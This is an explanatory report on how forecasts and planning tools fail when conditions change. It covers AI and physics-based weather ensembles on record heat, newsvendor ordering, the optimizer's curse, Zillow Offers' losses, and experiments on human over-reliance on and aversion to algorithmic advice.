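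In forecasts made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 24% over the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, WeatherGen by 21% and the statistical correction by 14%. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records that occurred, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble predicted, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every physics-based member predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, but the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

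Another measure is the share of records that exceeded every ensemble member's forecast. It also covers only days with a record, so forecasts that are too extreme can score well on it. The corrected physics-based ensemble scored about as well as the AI ensembles on this measure, partly because it forecast records too often. The Brier score is better evidence because it covers all days. WeatherNext 2 also forecast about the right number of records overall, with 97% as many occurring as its probabilities implied.

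Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, on heat, cold and wind in 2022. Their main score combines the probability of breaking a record with the margin, and includes days without records. Measured against ERA5, all four did better than ECMWF's ensemble on temperature two days ahead, by 18% to 34% for heat records and 34% to 41% for cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

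The results for wind were weaker. Three of the AI ensembles were 16% to 19% better two days ahead, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was 29% worse. For winds far beyond the old record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 lost their advantage at longer lead times.

Much of the improvement in heat forecasts came from days when no record occurred. For WeatherNext 2, such days accounted for about 99% of the gain two days ahead, and on the heat records that did occur, its overall forecasts were 3% worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it does not show that a model can predict a record heatwave.

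The AI ensembles' advantage on heat grew for more extreme records, reaching 55% to 62% at two standard deviations beyond the old record. The standard deviation here measures how much the month's highest temperature normally varies from year to year. However, only 28 of the 5,129 heat records were that extreme, and several may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also forecast such cases about eight times as often as they occurred, which made it easy to beat.

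### The choice of reference data

Nobody measures the weather in every grid cell, so researchers have to choose a reference to stand in for the truth. Two such references, ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis, often disagree about extremes. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The analysis has finer resolution and shows more detail in mountains and along coasts.

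The choice of reference can reverse the ranking of models. Van Velthoven and colleagues took the heat records that ERA5 shows for 2020 and measured the same two-day forecasts against each reference. HRES had a typical error of 0.87 °C against the analysis and 2.27 °C against ERA5. The three AI models had errors of 1.4 to 1.5 °C against either, so HRES was more accurate than they were against the analysis and less accurate against ERA5. Zhang and colleagues had measured the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the analysis, a common practice meant to avoid penalizing either kind of model. In a second test, they measured HRES and AI models against the analysis alone, and HRES again had smaller errors. Van Velthoven and colleagues' results suggest that HRES might have had larger temperature errors than the AI models if Zhang and colleagues had used ERA5 for all of them. For wind, HRES had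 smaller errors on observed records whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used, so this part of the April result is more secure.

The ensembles' scores also depend on the reference data, and an AI model seems to score best against the kind of data it was trained on. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched from ERA5 to the analysis, three of their four AI ensembles generally did worse than the physics-based one on heat, except for the more extreme records. The fourth, WeatherNext 2, had been trained partly on the analysis. When Wessel and colleagues switched from the analysis to ERA5, their AI ensembles lost their advantage on heat records in three-day forecasts, as measured by the Brier score, but kept it in forecasts for half a day later.

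Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both reference datasets also use station measurements. Wessel and colleagues found that, at 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. This is the best evidence that the AI ensembles' advantage on heat is real. About half of the station records were still hotter than any member of the AI ensembles forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

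### What a forecast user can conclude

These studies do not support a general rule that AI models fail when conditions go beyond past experience. The best probabilistic AI models seem to forecast heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, at least on 2022 data. ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution, so the gap may have changed. The evidence for AI models is weaker for wind, and none of the three October studies tested rain.

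A local record is also an easier test than it sounds, because a model trained on weather from around the world may have seen similar conditions elsewhere. A temperature that is new to London, for example, may be ordinary in Madrid. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly for this reason. A forecasting tool trained only on one shop's sales has no data from other places to draw on.

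For someone who has only single-value forecasts, the better model depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For every 100 heat records in the 2022 comparison, HRES missed 26 fewer than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms. HRES was the better choice if a miss was more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be true for a city that has to open cooling centres, but not for a factory that stops work at every warning. The calculation assumes that people act only when the forecast exceeds the old record. They could also act when an AI forecast comes within a degree of it, which would catch more records but also cause more false alarms.

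A probabilistic forecast lets the user choose the probability that triggers action. If preparing costs £10,000 and would prevent £100,000 of damage, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of the event is above 10%. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated for extreme events.

Zhang and colleagues recommend running AI and physics-based models in parallel. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke calls physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. The October results suggest that word is too strong for heat forecasts, but there are other reasons to keep physics-based models. Most AI models still need a physics-based system to estimate the current state of the atmosphere before they can start a forecast. The AI models in the April study also tended to make mistakes on the same events, so agreement between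 two of them is less reassuring than agreement between an AI model and a physics-based one.

Olivetti told Tandon that some of the major forecasting centres already run AI models alongside physics-based ones. ECMWF has an AI ensemble in operation. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites a 2025 item in the centre's newsletter entitled "AIFS ENS becomes operational". Neither source explains what forecasters do when the two kinds of model disagree about a coming record.

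## How a wrong forecast becomes a wrong plan

The shop's planning software calculates its proposed order from the forecast and two costs. Suppose every unit a customer wants but cannot buy costs the shop £3, mostly in lost profit, and every unit left over at the end of the week costs £1. Being a unit short costs more than having one left over, so the best order is somewhat higher than the forecast.

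### The ordering rule

Adding one more unit to the order saves £3 if demand turns out to be higher than the order and wastes £1 if it doesn't. The extra unit is worth ordering as long as

3 × P(demand exceeds the order) > 1 × P(demand does not exceed the order).

The two sides are equal when the order has a 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% chance of covering all demand. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a seller who must decide each morning how many newspapers to buy. On the bell curve, the 75% point lies 0.674 standard deviations above the average, so the software orders

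100 + 0.674 × 10 = 106.7, or about 107 units.

In stable times this order costs the shop about £13 a week on average, compared with £16 for an order of exactly 100. After the competitor closes, average demand is 140 but the order is still 107. The shop is then about 33 units short in a typical week, which costs it about £100. An order of 147 would have kept the cost at £13.

The seven units above the forecast are a safety margin, which the software calculates from the standard deviation. If the prediction interval is too narrow, the margin is too small, whether or not the manager ever looks at the interval.

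The cost of the old order also depends on the direction of the change. The table shows that cost after jumps of different sizes. The best order would cost £13 in every row.

| Average weekly demand after the change | Average units short | Average units left over | Average weekly cost of the old order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 46.7 | £47 |
| 80 | 0 | 26.8 | £27 |
| 100 (no change) | 1.5 | 8.2 | £13 |
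| 120 | 13.7 | 0.4 | £41 |
| 140 | 33.3 | 0 | £100 |

A forecast that is 40 units too low costs twice as much here as one that is 40 units too high. The two would look equally bad in a report that gives only the average size of the forecast errors.

### When sales records hide demand

The earlier calculations of how quickly refitting repairs a forecast assumed that the software receives each week's demand. But many shops record only sales, and a shop can't sell more than it has in stock. With 107 units on the shelf and demand around 140, the till records 107 sales nearly every week.

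Measured against recorded sales, the forecast of 100 then appears to be off by seven units instead of 40. Recorded sales also fall inside the prediction interval of 80.4 to 119.6 every week, so coverage appears close to 100%, although actual demand falls inside it in only about 2% of weeks. A manager who checks the forecast against the sales records will find little wrong with it.

Refitting on these records helps much less than refitting on true demand. If the software forecasts the average of the last 52 weeks and keeps its standard deviation at 10, its forecast after ten weeks is about 101, compared with 108 with true demand. After a full year, it is about 111 instead of 140. Exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2 reaches about 113 after ten weeks instead of 136.

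The forecast rises only because the shop orders a safety margin on top of it. Each week the shop sells about seven units more than the forecast, and these extra sales pull the next forecast up a little. If the shop ordered exactly what the tool forecast, it would order 100, sell 100 and record a perfect forecast every week. A fall in demand is easier to notice, because unsold units stay on the shelf.

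Better records would solve much of this problem. Under the rule, the shop will sell out in about one week in four, so a single sell-out means little, but five in a row would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand. Recording when the shop sells out is even more useful. If customers arrive evenly over a seven-day week, 107 units last about 5.35 days, and dividing 107 by the share of the week that had passed when they ran out gives the true weekly demand of 140. A bank that uses a model to refuse loans has a harder problem, because it never finds out whether those applicants would have repaid.

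### The optimizer's curse

Many planning tools estimate the value of several options, such as suppliers, routes or investments, and choose the one with the highest estimate. The chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average, because choosing the highest estimate favours overestimated options as well as good ones.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example. Three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who chooses the option with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

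The disappointment grows with the number of options. With ten equally good options the highest estimate averages 1.54, and with a hundred it averages 2.51. Software that searches through thousands of possible schedules is therefore especially prone to it. The disappointment also grows in proportion to the errors. If a change in conditions doubles the typical error, the average disappointment doubles too, although the estimates look no different.

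Real options usually differ in value, which reduces the optimizer's curse because a clearly better option is often chosen on merit. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some figures from a faulty simulation, but the corrected results still showed less disappointment when the true values were further apart.

Their remedy is to move each estimate towards what is normal for options of its kind, and to move unreliable estimates further. Suppose a typical product earns a shop £80 a week, and products vary around that figure with a standard deviation of £30. A long trial suggests that product A would earn £100, with a standard deviation of £10 for the error. A model with little relevant data suggests £120 for product B, with a standard deviation of £60. The weight on each estimate is the variance between products divided by the sum of that variance and the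 error variance:

A: 80 + 900 / (900 + 100) × (100 − 80) = £98

B: 80 + 900 / (900 + 3,600) × (120 − 80) = £88.

The correction reverses the choice. If both estimates had been equally reliable, it would have lowered the expected profit but left B ranked first. Smith and Winkler call this kind of adjustment "disciplined skepticism". A similar paper appeared a year later, and one of its authors writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a family of methods for this sort of correction. But the correction requires knowing what is normal and how large the errors are. If the shop estimates both from old data, a change in conditions can make the correction wrong as well.

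### Rules and costs from before the change

A planning tool can also give bad advice when its forecast is right. Suppose the shop's forecast now correctly predicts average demand of 140 units. Years ago, when demand was 100, somebody set a maximum order of 120 to prevent typing errors. The limit made no difference then, but now it cuts the best order from 147 to 120, which costs the shop about £60 a week. The manager needs to know why the limit was set, because it would be a real constraint if it reflected the size of the stockroom.

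The costs can become outdated too. Suppose the supplier stops taking back unsold units, so each leftover costs £6 instead of £1. The order should then have a 3 / (3 + 6) = 33% chance of covering all demand, which means ordering about 136 units, at an average cost of £33 a week. If nobody updates the cost setting, the software still orders 147, which costs £54 a week on average.

A wrong stock count has a similar effect. If the software misses 30 units on the shelf, it will order 30 too many. Starbucks introduced a stock-counting tool across its North American shops in September 2025. Maruccia reports in *Starbucks tried using AI to count syrup bottles* that the tool was meant partly to identify products that needed a refill. Engadget's *Starbucks abandons its AI inventory tool after only nine months* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the tool often miscounted items and confused similar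 types of milk, and that staff went back to counting by hand. Neither article reports that the miscounts led to excess orders.

### Zillow Offers: what the company forecast and lost

In 2018, Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes directly from their owners, repairing them and reselling them through a business called Zillow Offers. Zillow already published the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's current value, but to make money on resales it also had to predict what the home would sell for later. Chief executive Rich Barton said the business needed accurate price forecasts three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021).

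Zillow Group said on its November 2021 earnings call that it had tested this idea on historical data and in simulations, and had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on its homes. The pandemic then froze the housing market for a time, and afterwards prices rose at a rate Barton called unprecedented. In the second quarter of 2021, the business was 5.76 points above break-even. The error was in the company's favor, but it was still evidence that the forecasts were less accurate than the plan assumed. For the fourth quarter, the company expected to be five to seven points below break-even.

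Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, adding more than 6,600 to its inventory. On 18 October, the company announced that it would buy no more homes that year, citing a backlog of renovations. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), Bloomberg reported on 1 November that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, and the next day the company announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its workforce.

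Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million that day because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down was part of a $422 million pre-tax loss in the division that contained Zillow Offers. In the statement, Barton said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had already agreed to buy. The shop can correct next week's order as soon as the manager notices the mistake, but Zillow had to complete purchases at prices it knew were too high.

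The forecast of these losses was also wrong. In February 2022, Zillow Group reported that it had lost less than expected on its stock of homes in the fourth quarter. Barton said the company was selling homes faster and at better prices than it had projected, according to RISMedia (2022). The division still lost $650 million in 2021 by Zillow Group's own measure, which excludes interest, taxes and certain other costs. The lower-than-expected losses fit Barton's statement that forecasts had missed in both directions, and they are a reason not to describe the case simply as an algorithm that always set prices too high.

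### Which houses Zillow ended up buying

A buyer whose estimates are right on average can still overpay on average, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose a company offers what it thinks each house is worth, and its estimates have a standard deviation of 5% around the true value. If owners know the true value and accept every offer above it, the company buys half the houses and overpays by an average of 4%, or $12,000 on a $300,000 house. If owners accept only the most generous tenth of the offers, the average overpayment is 8.8%. This is similar to the optimizer's curse, except that the sellers do the choosing.

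Zillow's published error rates are large enough to make this effect possible. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. Zillow told Fortune (2022) that most of the homes it bought were not yet on the market, so the larger figure is probably more relevant. But Zillow's offers drew on more information than the Zestimate, and the Zestimate did not forecast resale prices.

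On the earnings call, Barton said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. Some of the others may have turned down offers that were too low, but owners also decline because they decide not to move or dislike the fees. Testing the explanation properly would require the later sale prices of homes whose owners refused Zillow's offer.

The published evidence that Zillow overpaid is strong for some houses but hard to generalize. Fortune describes one house that Zillow bought for $350,000, relisted almost immediately for $366,000 and sold three months later for $329,000. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) reports on a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that Zillow owned and was trying to sell. That sample probably exaggerates the problem, since well-priced homes sell quickly and would often have been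 sold already.

### The dispute over who set the prices

Investors who sued Zillow give a different account of the failure. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarizes their allegations in *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022). The investors say Zillow underestimated how fast prices were rising, missed its targets for buying homes, and responded by announcing in June 2021 that the Zestimate would react faster to market trends. They also say that from about June to August, under a programme called Project Ketchup, Zillow raised its offers by an average of 4% to 8% above the prices its algorithm and its own analysts had recommended.

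If this is right, people at Zillow made the overpayments worse by overriding the algorithm. In *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), the same court describes an allegation that managers added as much as 7% and that purchases more than doubled in one quarter. The investors also say that Zillow cut contractors' pay and gave them less work. Many then refused jobs, and homes that Zillow could not renovate piled up. The company blames the backlog on a labour shortage and on overestimating how quickly it could expand.

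The investors also say staff had less control over individual prices. Originally, a pricing expert visited a home and adjusted its Zestimate before Zillow made an offer. From February 2021, in some markets, the Zestimate became the initial offer without an expert's involvement. This is consistent with the claim that managers raised prices. A general increase of several per cent doesn't account for problems that an expert can notice in a particular house, such as a damp cellar.

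No court has decided whether these allegations are true. The judge allowed most of the case to proceed in 2022 and let the investors sue as a group in 2024. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027.

Opendoor's results cast some doubt on the idea that the market alone was to blame. RISMedia's *Leading iBuyer Opendoor Shrugs Off Zillow Crash With Strong Q3* (2021) reports that Opendoor, which also bought and resold homes, purchased 15,181 in the same quarter and had strong results. One good quarter doesn't prove that its forecasts were better, since Zillow had also done well the quarter before, but Opendoor was buying in the same national boom and on a larger scale.

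## Why people keep following the tool

If the investors' account of Zillow is right, managers there paid too much because they departed from their algorithm's prices. The shop faces the opposite danger of following the tool after conditions have changed. Its competitor has closed, but the screen still shows an order of 107 units, and the manager approves it every week. Some users in that position never look for signs of trouble, while others have doubts but comply because it is easier or safer for them.

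### How success reduces checking

Checking takes time, and people rarely find a problem when the tool is reliable. Suppose the manager takes ten minutes, worth £3, to check the shelves and the error report. Under the ordering rule described earlier, the jump in demand from 100 to 140 units costs the shop about an extra £87 a week until somebody notices. If a check always reveals such a jump, the cheapest routine is to check every three weeks when the chance of a jump in any week is 1 in 100, and every eight weeks when it is 1 in 1,000.

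A year without a jump is only weak evidence that jumps are rare. If the weekly chance of a jump is 1 in 100, a year passes without one 59% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, this happens 95% of the time, which is only 1.6 times as often. During such a year, the manager learns a lot about the tool's accuracy in ordinary weeks but very little about how often conditions change.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested how the consistency of an automated system's reliability affects people's attention. In four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulation, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched gauges and corrected faults. Participants had to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%,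 and alternated between those two levels every ten minutes for others.

Participants caught about 33% of the system's misses when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied. Average reliability was the same in both cases, so constant reliability seems to have reduced checking. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants caught the misses well whether or not reliability varied.

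A forecasting tool in a stable market resembles the constant system, and its user usually has other work to do. But the faults in the simulation came within minutes of one another, whereas a planner may go for years without seeing a serious break. The experiment is good evidence that people shift their attention away from a steady tool, but its percentages don't apply to weekly ordering.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research that followed. They concluded that complacency arises mainly when people have several tasks at once, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. They also proposed that complacency reinforces itself, because each unchecked decision that turns out well makes the next check seem less necessary. They argued that automation bias also depends partly on attention.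 In some experiments, people who followed a wrong recommendation had looked at the information that contradicted it but had apparently not taken it in.

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Someone who divides their attention sensibly between three tasks will still miss some faults, so researchers need to show that people checked the gauges less often than they should have. Eye-tracking studies only partly address this. Parasuraman and Manzey describe one in which air traffic controllers who missed a conflict had looked at the radar less than those who caught it. This confirms that attention matters, but not how much checking would have been best. The distinction affects what an organisation should do, because telling people who already divide their time well to be more vigilant will only take attention away from something else.

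### Telling a lasting change from an odd week

A manager who does check, and finds that demand was 40 units above the forecast, still has to decide what that means. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied this kind of judgement without a forecasting tool. In their first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw coloured balls, starting from a bin of mostly red ones. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. After each of the ten draws in a round, participants stated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more for accurate answers. They did 18 rounds and knew the mix in each bin and the chance of a switch.

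The right answer depends on the colours drawn, how different the two bins are, and how often switches happen. Participants paid too much attention to the colours and too little to the other two factors, a pattern Massey and Wu call system neglect. Massey and Wu measured it by fitting a formula to the group's median answers, to estimate the chance of a switch and the strength of the evidence that people seemed to have in mind. The table applies those estimates to the two most extreme settings, after a single blue draw.

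| Setting | Actual chance of a switch before each draw | Chance people seemed to assume | How much likelier a blue ball is from the blue bin | Ratio people seemed to assume | Correct probability of a switch after one blue ball | Probability implied by the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, with weak evidence | 2% | 3.4% | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 3% | 7% |
| Unstable, with strong evidence | 20% | 10% | 9 times | 5.5 times | 69% | 38% |

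According to the formula, people see change too readily where it is rare and the evidence is weak, and too slowly where it is common and the evidence is strong. In the raw answers, however, participants revised their estimates too little in 11 of the 12 settings, including the stable one with weak evidence. There, a blue ball typically raised the estimate by 2 percentage points when it should have raised it by 6. In the unstable setting with strong evidence, the estimate rose by 12 points instead of 23. The raw answers therefore better support a relative conclusion, that the shortfall in percentage points is largest when change is frequent and the data are clear. An online retailer with exact daily figures in a fast-moving market would face these conditions.

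Participants learned the correct answer after every round. This helped a little in the early rounds, but the pattern persisted to the end. Managers get less help, because nobody tells them how often competitors close or what demand would look like afterwards.

Some delay is reasonable, though. Suppose a small festival lifts demand to about 140 in one random week a year, and a competitor closes once in ten years. After one week at 140, a festival is ten times as likely an explanation as a closure. After two such weeks, the closure is about five times as likely, because two festivals seldom fall in successive weeks. After three, it is about 270 times as likely. The manager is right to wait a week before distrusting the forecast, but has no good reason to still be waiting in the fourth. This assumes the shop knows its true demand, not only its sales.

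### How people use advice after a shift

Kim and Park (2024), in *Trust Dynamics in Financial Decision Making*, tested whether people rely less on advice after a level shift. They asked 157 people recruited online to forecast a stock price in 30 rounds. In each round, participants made a forecast, saw advice and then gave a final forecast. Some read that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert, although the numbers were the same. In the 17th round, the price jumped far outside its usual range. For some participants it stayed there, and for others it came back down in the next round.

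The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, a standard measure in such experiments:

weight of advice = (final forecast − initial forecast) / (advice − initial forecast).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. If the shop's manager expects to sell 140 units, sees the tool's forecast of 100 and settles on 126, the weight is 14/40, or 0.35.

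After the lasting jump, the weight people gave to advice from the supposed human expert fell by 0.151. The weight they gave to advice from the supposed AI fell by only 0.065, which could be due to chance (p = 0.06). If a manager's forecast and the tool's were 40 units apart, a fall of 0.065 would change the final forecast by less than three units. After the one-off jump, neither weight changed significantly. People therefore sensibly forgave an isolated error, but they barely reduced their reliance on the AI when conditions had changed for good.

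This result does not prove over-reliance. It was reasonable to follow the advice again once it had adjusted to the new price, and an average over all the later rounds cannot separate justified from unjustified reliance. The size of the gap between AI and human advice is also uncertain. The two falls differ by 0.086, but the difference is 0.151 in the paper's regressions, or 0.111 with additional controls.

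Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, looked at what happens after a single bad forecast. Participants played a flood-protection manager deciding how high to stack sandbags, and lost money for every centimetre by which the wall differed from the actual water level. The advice in the first of ten rounds was badly wrong, and following it cost 30% of the starting money. All the later advice was good. As in Kim and Park's experiment, participants got the same advice, labelled "algorithm" for some and "expert" for others.

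The researchers expected people to turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert after the error, but the 87 participants they analysed did not. Between the second round and the tenth, the weight participants gave the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.3 more than the weight they gave the expert's. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect after the error, and the later difference is only weakly significant in one of the two analyses. The experiment also did not involve a lasting change in conditions. The algorithm's next nine forecasts were good, so participants were right to return to it. Someone who learned from this to expect errors to be temporary would be badly prepared for a change that made the algorithm keep failing.

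People may even rely on a model more when a case is unfamiliar. In a randomized experiment on covariate shift (Chiang and Yin, 2021, *You'd Better Stop!*), participants followed the model more often on cases unlike its training data than on cases similar to it. A plausible explanation is that the unfamiliar cases were also harder for the participants. If so, people turn to the tool for help on the cases its training covers least.

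When people get little feedback on a model's performance, their reliance on it depends partly on whether it agrees with them on the cases they feel sure about (Lu and Yin, 2021, *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*). Judging a model this way is reasonable in stable times but can mislead after a shift. A manager and a tool that both learned from the same five years will agree that a normal week means 100 units. Their agreement is almost no evidence that the tool will be right about the week after the closure, because those five years included no week like it.

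### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

After conditions change, the honest forecast is sometimes that nobody knows yet. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people still admit they don't know when a language model offers them an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

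In the first experiment, participants without the model withheld an answer on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. Some of the model's replies had failed to load, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved replies. The difference grew, with rates of 44% without the model and 3% with it.

Later experiments added payments, with participants earning 10 cents for a correct answer, losing 10 cents for a wrong one and receiving nothing for declining. The table shows the results of the third study, which had 843 participants. The share of wrong answers is the remainder after correct and declined answers, and the last column is calculated from the payment rule.

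| Condition | Correct | Wrong | Withheld | Average result per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 40% | 32% | – |
| AI available, no money at stake | 11% | 87% | 2% | – |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 32% | 41% | loss of 0.5 cents |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 76% | 8% | loss of 6 cents |

With AI available, participants gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some must have abandoned correct answers they would otherwise have given. Money made them more careful, and they consulted the model for an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, but they still withheld far fewer answers than people without the model. The results were much the same in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

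Participants were more confident with AI even when their accuracy fell. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants without AI and without money at stake rated theirs at about 30 out of 100, compared with 76 for those who had AI. Capraro told IBM's online magazine, Think, that the behaviour looked more like "outsourcing the judgment altogether" than like getting a second opinion.

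Marcoccia and colleagues argue that such deference cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that, and anyone used to language models had some reason to expect a correct answer. Language models answer many factual questions correctly, and the three leading models that the researchers tried on the same six questions often got all but the hardest one right. The experiments are still relevant to changing conditions, which put people in a similar position. Their experience elsewhere suggests that the tool is good, and nothing on the screen warns them that this case is different. The experiments do not show how often people would go wrong with a tool that is usually right, and none of the questions involved forecasting.

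The preprint also describes experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied whether an AI's answers were right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment for accuracy nor time pressure removed the effect. The two sets of experiments had consistent results on confidence, which makes that finding more credible.

### When people abandon a tool instead

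Much research on forecasting has found that people trust forecasting tools too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants then chose whether their pay should depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

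Logg, Minson and Moore reached a different conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They gave people identical advice on tasks such as guessing someone's weight from a photograph, labeled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. Participants generally gave more weight to the advice labeled as an algorithm's. This preference was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's, and among people with forecasting expertise. National security professionals relied less on the advice than ordinary participants did, which made their answers less accurate.

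The two sets of results are compatible, because the experiments put people in different situations. Logg and colleagues mostly asked for single estimates without telling participants how accurate the algorithm had been. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants saw the errors and had to choose one forecaster for all later forecasts. People seem to start with a fairly good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see mistakes.

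In their review of earlier work, Leffrang and colleagues report that people are less averse to algorithms on tasks they regard as objective, and more averse when they are experts or when the algorithm acts with little human involvement. People also relied more on an algorithm after watching it improve. A stock forecast in a busy office has most of the features that favour appreciation, because the task is numerical and the user seldom sees the errors. Aversion is more likely when an experienced doctor sees a program fail on one of her own patients. People are also more willing to use a forecast that they can adjust.

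Both patterns can occur after the same shift, so people may trust a tool for too long and then distrust it for too long. While the shop's sales records hide the true demand, the manager sees hardly any error and has no reason to turn against the tool. Once the failure becomes obvious, the manager may stop using the tool and keep avoiding it even after somebody has refitted it. If the manager's own forecasts scatter twice as widely as the refitted tool's, ordering by them costs about £25 a week, compared with £13 with the tool.

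Neglecting good advice can also have much worse consequences than a few unsold units. Leffrang and colleagues mention the July 2021 floods in Germany, which killed more than 100 people. Forecasts had warned of flooding, but officials acted too late. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a recent study of general advice-taking, which found that people use good advice less than they could. In many experiments with numerical estimates, people move only about a third of the way towards the advice. People deferred much more on the film questions, perhaps because many of them had no answer of their own to start from. A planner facing conditions nobody has seen before may have no estimate of their own either.

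### Why people comply despite their doubts

In all these experiments, participants were free to ignore the advice, and no employer was watching. At work, a person can be fairly sure a forecast is wrong and still follow it.

The design of the screen can make it easier to follow the tool than to correct it. If the proposed order goes out unless somebody changes it, approving it requires no action, while correcting it requires a decision, a new number and possibly a reason. Defaults like this strongly influence people even when their own money is at stake. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation rose sharply, and many employees kept the contribution rate and investment fund that the company had set, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. This may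 be partly because people take a default for a recommendation. An order proposed by planning software is a recommendation, so people are probably even less likely to change it.

Workload adds to the effect. Suppose a buyer for a chain of shops has two hours to approve 300 proposed orders, or 24 seconds for each. Changing an order takes five minutes, because the company requires a written explanation. Correcting ten orders would take 50 minutes and leave about 14 seconds for each of the other 290. Every correction makes the buyer more likely to miss another mistake, so even a conscientious buyer will change only the orders that look most clearly wrong. The company may have good reasons to ask for explanations, since careless changes are also expensive. But when conditions change for many products at once, the buyer has to make more corrections in the same two hours.

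Fear of blame can also lead people to follow the tool. Suppose a buyer thinks a change to the software's proposed order has a 70% chance of being right. The company saves £100 if the change is right and loses £100 if it is wrong, so the change is worth £40 to the company on average. But the buyer is thanked for a good change and reprimanded for a bad one, and the reprimand feels five times as important as the thanks. Nobody blames the buyer for a bad order that the software proposed. For the buyer, the change therefore makes sense only if it has more than about an 83% chance of being right. At 70%, the buyer approves the software's order, and the company misses the average gain of £40.

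Some evidence suggests that people do assign blame in this way. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation of unusual treatment gave the doctor no similar protection. The study used written scenarios rather than court trials, but a doctor who expected juries to think this way would have a personal reason to follow a system that recommends the usual course. After conditions change, that course may be wrong.

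Accountability can make people more or less likely to follow a tool, depending partly on what they are accountable for. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on automation when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. Staff who are judged by outcomes have a reason to look for the tool's errors, while staff who are judged by how closely they follow the tool have a reason to overlook them.

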